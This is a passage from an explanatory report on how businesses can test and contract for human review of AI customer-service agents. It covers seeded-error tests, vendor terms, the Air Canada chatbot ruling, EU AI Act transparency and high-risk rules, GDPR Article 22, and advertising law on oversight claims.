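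The shop can also imitate shadow running without a special feature. The owner could take 100 old emails, remove the personal details, put them through a trial version and compare the drafts with the replies the shop sent. That might take a day. If ten of the drafts are wrong, the owner has learned roughly how often the product makes mistakes on the shop's own emails, which a card would not show.

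The shop can also run a small seeded-error test. If staff catch 14 of 20 wrong drafts, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 50% to 90%. That is too wide to publish, but it shows that the shop can't count on staff to catch every error. The owner will also see which errors got through and, if staff missed mistakes about returns, can put the returns policy beside the approval button. Once the product is live, friends can pose as customers and ask questions the owner knows the answers to.

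### Objections and replies

These tests cost money, which the deployer may have bought the software to save. A test with 60 errors might take 15 hours: ten to prepare, three for reviewers to complete and two to score. For a retailer that already spends 150 hours a week on review, that is a tenth of one week's total, and the test would show whether the review is worth paying for. Marking 500 shadow replies at three minutes each would take another 25 hours. A business whose AI agent only gives out opening hours could reasonably skip both tests and read a few conversations a week.

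The objection about staff is more serious. A log that times every decision to the second is a surveillance tool, and planted errors can feel like traps. Reviewers who expect punishment for quick approvals may leave drafts open while they do something else, which wastes time and makes the timings unreliable. The deployer can replace names with codes, report results by team, delete detailed timings after a few weeks and agree these rules with staff beforehand. It should also check local employment and data protection law, which may require it to inform or consult staff.

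The test also includes too few errors per person to rank employees fairly. If five reviewers share 60 planted errors, each sees 12. Someone who catches eight has a catch rate of 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 93%. An extreme pattern still needs follow-up. If one reviewer code approves hundreds of refunds without opening them, a manager needs to find out why, and the agreed rules should say who may look up the name. The reason may be a target that nobody could meet while reading each request.

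Vendors may object that logs and test results reveal trade secrets. They have a fair case for withholding prompts, other deployers' data and the exact wording of hostile tests, which would help attackers. But a deployer needs none of these to measure its own reviewers' catch rate, and a log of what its own staff approved reveals little about how the model works. A vendor can redact sensitive records, show them on a shared screen or let an independent auditor read them under a confidentiality agreement.

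## Who is answerable under contracts and law

If a wrong refund email gets past a retailer's reviewers and misleads someone, who pays depends first on the retailer's contract with its vendor, which the vendor usually wrote. A seeded-error test can show that reviewers miss three wrong emails in ten, but it doesn't determine who pays for the mistakes.

### What Intercom's terms leave to the deployer

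Intercom's AI agent, Fin, replies directly to end customers. Sher's guide for deployers' legal and security teams, *Intercom AI Products*, makes the deployer responsible for testing the content, guidance and procedures Fin works from before it goes live. This applies even if the instructions came from an Intercom template or an AI wrote them. The deployer must also judge whether its use of the product is appropriate for its industry and legal duties.

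Intercom has a reasonable argument for this, because the retailer wrote the returns article and knows what its regulator expects. But Sher confirms that Intercom remains liable if one of its AI suppliers, such as OpenAI, causes a breach of its data protection agreement. So Intercom is responsible for how its suppliers handle the email from the owner of the broken kettle, but not for what Fin tells her.

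Intercom (2025) warned in its *Additional Product Terms* that output "may contain material inaccuracies". The version that took effect on 28 August 2025, since replaced, barred deployers from relying on output, or encouraging others to rely on it, without evaluating its accuracy, for example through human review. In that version, Intercom gave no warranties for the output and no indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses.

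The ban on encouraging others to rely on output, read literally, is hard to reconcile with an AI agent that answers the public by itself. The kettle's owner will rely on Fin's reply about refunds, which nobody at the retailer will have evaluated first. On a more generous reading, testing Fin beforehand and sampling its conversations would count as evaluation. A retailer that did neither would be in a weak position in a dispute.

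Intercom's *Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids automated decisions that affect a person's "safety, rights, well-being" or have legal or similarly significant effects. In many countries the buyer of a faulty kettle has a legal right to a repair or refund, so an automatic refusal might break the policy. Intercom probably doesn't mean to ban routine refund decisions, since it sells procedures that tell Fin what to do. A retailer should still ask Intercom to confirm this in writing, because Intercom can suspend an account without notice for a violation.

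Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* (2025) counts Fin as available when it "can generate text responses to customer inquiries". Fin would therefore count as available even if it gave every end customer the wrong refund period for a week. Under Intercom's *Terms of Service*, a deployer that objects to a change made partway through its subscription can leave and recover the fees it paid in advance, but gets nothing else.

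Other vendors use similar terms. The *Product Specific Terms* of Helpshift, another customer service software company, contain the same warning about inaccuracies as Intercom's, word for word. *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*, a blog post by PromptArmor, which sells alerts about changes to vendors' terms, describes terms from the data software company Splunk. These make buyers primarily responsible for reviewing and approving what Splunk's AI agents do, including "human-in-the-loop controls". They also appear to require buyers to indemnify Splunk against claims that arise from a buyer's failure to apply the required oversight.

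Hivebrite, which makes software for online communities, includes a "Human Oversight" clause in its *AI Addendum to the Master Subscription Agreement* that makes the buyer responsible for reviewing the output. Under these contracts, the buyer agrees to do the human oversight.

### When a card binds the vendor

A card is usually a web page that isn't part of the contract. Many software contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which only the documents named in the contract count. If the retailer's contract has such a clause and doesn't name the card, the vendor can probably change or delete a statement about oversight without breaching the contract. The retailer may still have a claim if a false statement of fact persuaded it to sign, but the rules vary by country and contracts often try to exclude such claims.

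Some vendors openly disclaim their documents. Talkdesk, which makes contact-centre software, publishes notices that deployers can show to end customers. Talkdesk offers these "for informational purposes only", gives no warranty that they are accurate and disclaims liability for any harm from relying on them. Several of the notices state that end customers can ask for a live agent "at any time". A deployer that copies this wording makes the promise in its own name, and the promise applies at night as well as during working hours.

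To make a card binding, the contract should name the dated version, attach a copy, and specify which document takes precedence if two conflict. Intercom's product terms override its main agreement, so their accuracy disclaimer could override a card attached to the main agreement.

The contract then needs specific promises. These examples are for the invented retailer.

| Clause | What the vendor could promise |
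|---|---|
| Named review practice | The software won't send a refund email until a service agent has opened and accepted it, and it won't allow bulk approval |
| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it replaces the base model or changes the approval screen or escalation rules |
| Access to logs | The retailer can download who opened, accepted and changed each draft, and the vendor keeps these records for 12 months |
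| Audit rights | The retailer or its auditor may run seeded-error tests and inspect the approval settings |
| Remedies | If the software sends a refund email without approval, the vendor covers the resulting loss up to an agreed limit, and the retailer may leave with a refund after repeated failures |

The notice clause would cover changes like the unannounced model updates to Microsoft's Copilot. The audit clause matters because standard terms can restrict testing. Intercom, for example, forbids deployers to "probe, scan, or test the vulnerability" of its systems. That shouldn't prevent a seeded-error test of the retailer's own staff, but the retailer may need permission to try hostile prompts.

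A vendor can't promise that the retailer's own employees will read what they approve. If the vendor or a contractor supplies the reviewers, the contract should also set their minimum hours and the share of errors they must catch.

A small shop usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. It can still save a dated copy of the card, ask by email whether the card describes the version it is buying, and keep the reply. These records would help the shop show what the vendor told it before it paid.

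### The end customer's claim against the deployer

The end customer has no contract with the vendor and may not know the vendor exists. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel.

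Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's reply had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

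After Moffatt complained, an Air Canada employee reviewed the chatbot's answer, admitted that it had used "misleading words" and said the company would update the chatbot. The update may have helped later passengers, but Moffatt had already paid the full fare and still had to bring a claim.

The tribunal's decision against Air Canada doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal had no information about what kind of software the chatbot was. Its reasoning is still likely to appeal to judges elsewhere, because the tribunal treated the chatbot like any other part of the company's website. A product card that mentioned a human in the loop wouldn't have helped Air Canada unless the human had stopped the wrong answer from reaching the customer.

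A deployer in Air Canada's position would then try to recover its losses from its vendor, but under terms like Intercom's it would probably get nothing. These losses can be manageable. In the earlier escalation example, 288 wrong answers a week reached the retailer's customers. If one in 50 led to a successful £60 claim, the retailer would pay about £350 a week, plus the cost of handling claims. An insurer or an airline could lose far more from a single wrong answer.

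### The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, imposes separate duties. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers (normally the vendors) to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "obvious" narrowly. They list helpdesk chatbots among the systems that need a notice, because people may mistake the replies for human ones. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

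A vendor is exempt from this disclosure duty when a service agent uses an AI tool to help write to an end customer, because the customer is dealing with a person. But the European Commission warns vendors not to use the "mere possibility" of human review to avoid disclosure. If a service mixes AI and human replies, the AI-generated ones need disclosure unless people acting as the end customer's main contact have "properly reviewed and sent" them.

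An AI agent that replies on its own and passes difficult cases to staff therefore needs a notice, while a tool that suggests replies for staff to use normally doesn't. A system in which staff spend two seconds approving each long email before it is sent is harder to classify, because the Commission doesn't define "properly reviewed" for customer service.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines human review for the part of Article 50 that covers published text on matters of public interest. The review must be a "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Checking spelling or grammar doesn't count. This definition doesn't govern refund emails, but a retailer could use its wording in a contract with an outsourced contact centre.

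One clear notice at the start will usually be enough, but a notice in the terms and conditions isn't, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". The Commission also expects the software to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, which include complaints handling, so many contact centres could be affected.

Intercom and Talkdesk both tell deployers to make these disclosures. Such terms can settle which company makes them, but they don't remove the vendor's legal duty, because the Commission holds providers responsible regardless of who deploys the system. A retailer could also become a provider if it modifies an existing AI system and launches it under its own name. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

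### Why most customer service bots escape the stricter rules

The AI Act has much stricter documentation rules for "high-risk" systems, which would answer many of a buyer's questions. Article 13 requires instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known limitations and human oversight measures. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

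These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left the wording of the three articles unchanged. A high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

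Most customer service bots will remain outside the rules even then, because tracking parcels and issuing refunds are not among the sensitive uses the rules cover. Those uses include recruiting and evaluating workers, deciding who gets credit, pricing life and health insurance, and determining access to education or public benefits. The Act therefore doesn't require the vendor of an ordinary support bot to publish an error rate or describe how people review the bot's output, so those parts of its product card are voluntary.

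A product can become high-risk if a deployer uses it differently. A bank's AI agent that gives out opening hours is not high-risk, but one that assesses whether a person can afford a larger loan probably is. Software that detects callers' anger from their voices is also likely to be high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition based on biometric data. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying systems, which may settle some borderline cases.

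Less obviously, using a system to monitor staff can also make it high-risk. Intercom's CX Score rates the quality of support conversations, and Sher warns that using it to evaluate service agents could make it a high-risk system. Intercom forbids that use. Before using other conversation-scoring software in performance reviews, deployers should check whether that use would make it high-risk.

A deployer that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider. The original vendor must normally help by supplying technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing. But under the European Union's amended rules, a vendor does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. Intercom's 2025 terms contained such a ban. A deployer that ignored this kind of ban could take on all of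 a provider's duties without any right to the documents it needed to meet them.

### Meaningful human involvement under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to ordinary customer service bots whenever they handle personal data. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

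Refusing a £30 refund probably isn't significant enough for Article 22. Cancelling a contract is significant enough, according to guidelines Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Closing the account of someone who depends on it for income can be too, as Uber's drivers established. A contact centre may therefore need meaningful review for only a few kinds of decision.

Under the guidelines, human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. Having a person routinely apply the software's recommendation, with no real influence on the result, doesn't take the decision outside Article 22. Bulk approval of account closures would almost certainly not count as meaningful involvement.

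In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's fraud score if service agents nearly always close the accounts it flags. A low override rate could then count against the deployer, unless the deployer had records of what agents read and when they disagreed with the score.

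Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, so deployers should check the current text. Neither law sets a minimum time for human review or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

### Laws that give end customers a person

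Spain's customer service law of December 2025 covers large companies, and suppliers of basic services such as energy and telecoms whatever their size. It bars them from relying on automated systems alone and entitles callers to ask for a person. Companies are supposed to answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average. They have until the end of December 2026 to adapt.

If 1,000 of the invented retailer's end customers asked for a person each week, about 950 would have to reach one within three minutes. The retailer can check this from its phone records, which makes the duty much easier to enforce than a promise of "human oversight". But the law that guarantees this access doesn't require anyone to check the software's answers.

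EU rules on financial services sold at a distance, which have applied since June 2026, give consumers a similar right. If a company uses a chatbot or another online tool to explain a loan or an insurance policy, the consumer can ask for a person before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards.

US federal law gives customers no general right to reach a person. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, introduced in the Senate in July 2025, would require companies to disclose their use of AI at the start of a contact and transfer customers to a human agent in the United States on request. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it.

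### False claims about oversight

A vague oversight statement is most likely to cause trouble under advertising law. In the United States, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule and has protected small businesses as well as individual consumers. The company has to hold the evidence for its claim, so a buyer doesn't have to prove first that nobody was reviewing anything.

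Lustigman and Greenbaum (2026), in *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges*, advise companies to start by asking what a reasonable customer would understand a claim to mean. They note that "AI-powered customer service" may suggest little or no human involvement, even when the product only drafts replies for people to review. The same question applies to a "human in the loop" field. If reasonable buyers take it to mean that a person approves each reply, the vendor could need evidence that this happens, even if its engineers meant only that people labelled the training data.

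That argument is plausible but untested, since no regulator seems to have brought a case over a phrase like this on a product card. The FTC's AI cases have mostly involved bolder claims. Workado advertised an AI content detector as 98% accurate, but Lustigman and Greenbaum report that independent testing found it was closer to 53%. DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer, and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Both companies settled. The FTC's case against Air AI centred on promises about earnings and refunds.

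Texas has looked more closely at how a company measured its errors. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor support them.

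A vendor that advertised "our reviewers catch 99% of serious errors" would have to answer the same questions: what counts as a serious error, who planted or found the errors, and how many there were. These are good questions for a buyer to ask even if no regulator does.

Cases like these may also discourage vendors from publishing numbers. Pieces got into trouble over a precise figure, and a vaguer claim such as "clinically reviewed" would have been harder to challenge. A vendor can reduce the risk by publishing the method and the interval with the figure, as T-Tech did for its critical errors.

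Deployers have to support their claims too. Lustigman and Greenbaum warn deployers against using a vendor's marketing as their evidence. If the retailer copies "human-reviewed responses" from a vendor's website onto its own, it needs to know that its own staff review the responses. In the EU, the ban on misleading consumers would cover the retailer's statement. A vendor's card written for businesses normally falls under separate, narrower rules. Presto's claims led to a case under US securities law because it had made them to investors.

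### What a vague statement can breach

Customerly, which sells a support agent called Aura, tells deployers that every AI response "can be reviewed in the admin panel". Customerly is claiming only that review is possible, so the statement would be hard to challenge under any of these laws as long as the panel works. The risk is higher when a company claims that people actually review the responses, or relies on their review to meet a legal duty.

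| Statement and practice | What it could breach | What it probably escapes |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's card has "Human in the loop: Yes", and no replies need approval | US advertising law, if reasonable buyers would expect approval | The contract, unless it includes the card |
| A vendor omits the AI notice because staff "can review" replies | Article 50 of the AI Act | The high-risk rules, for an ordinary support bot |
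| A retailer tells end customers that people review every reply, but staff read 2% | Consumer protection law | GDPR Article 22, if the replies concern only small refunds |
| A marketplace says people decide account closures, but staff approve them in bulk | GDPR Article 22 and consumer protection law | Spain's rule on access to a person, if sellers can still reach one |
| A large Spanish retailer promises a live agent "at any time", but nobody answers | Spain's customer service law and consumer protection law | Article 50, if the same notice discloses the AI |

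The first row describes the statement buyers are most likely to see, and the law does the least about it. A regulator would have to show how buyers understood the phrase, and is unlikely to spend months on that unless many of them had lost money. The retailer can get a more dependable remedy by having the vendor replace "Yes" with a description of the approval step and putting that description in the contract before signing.
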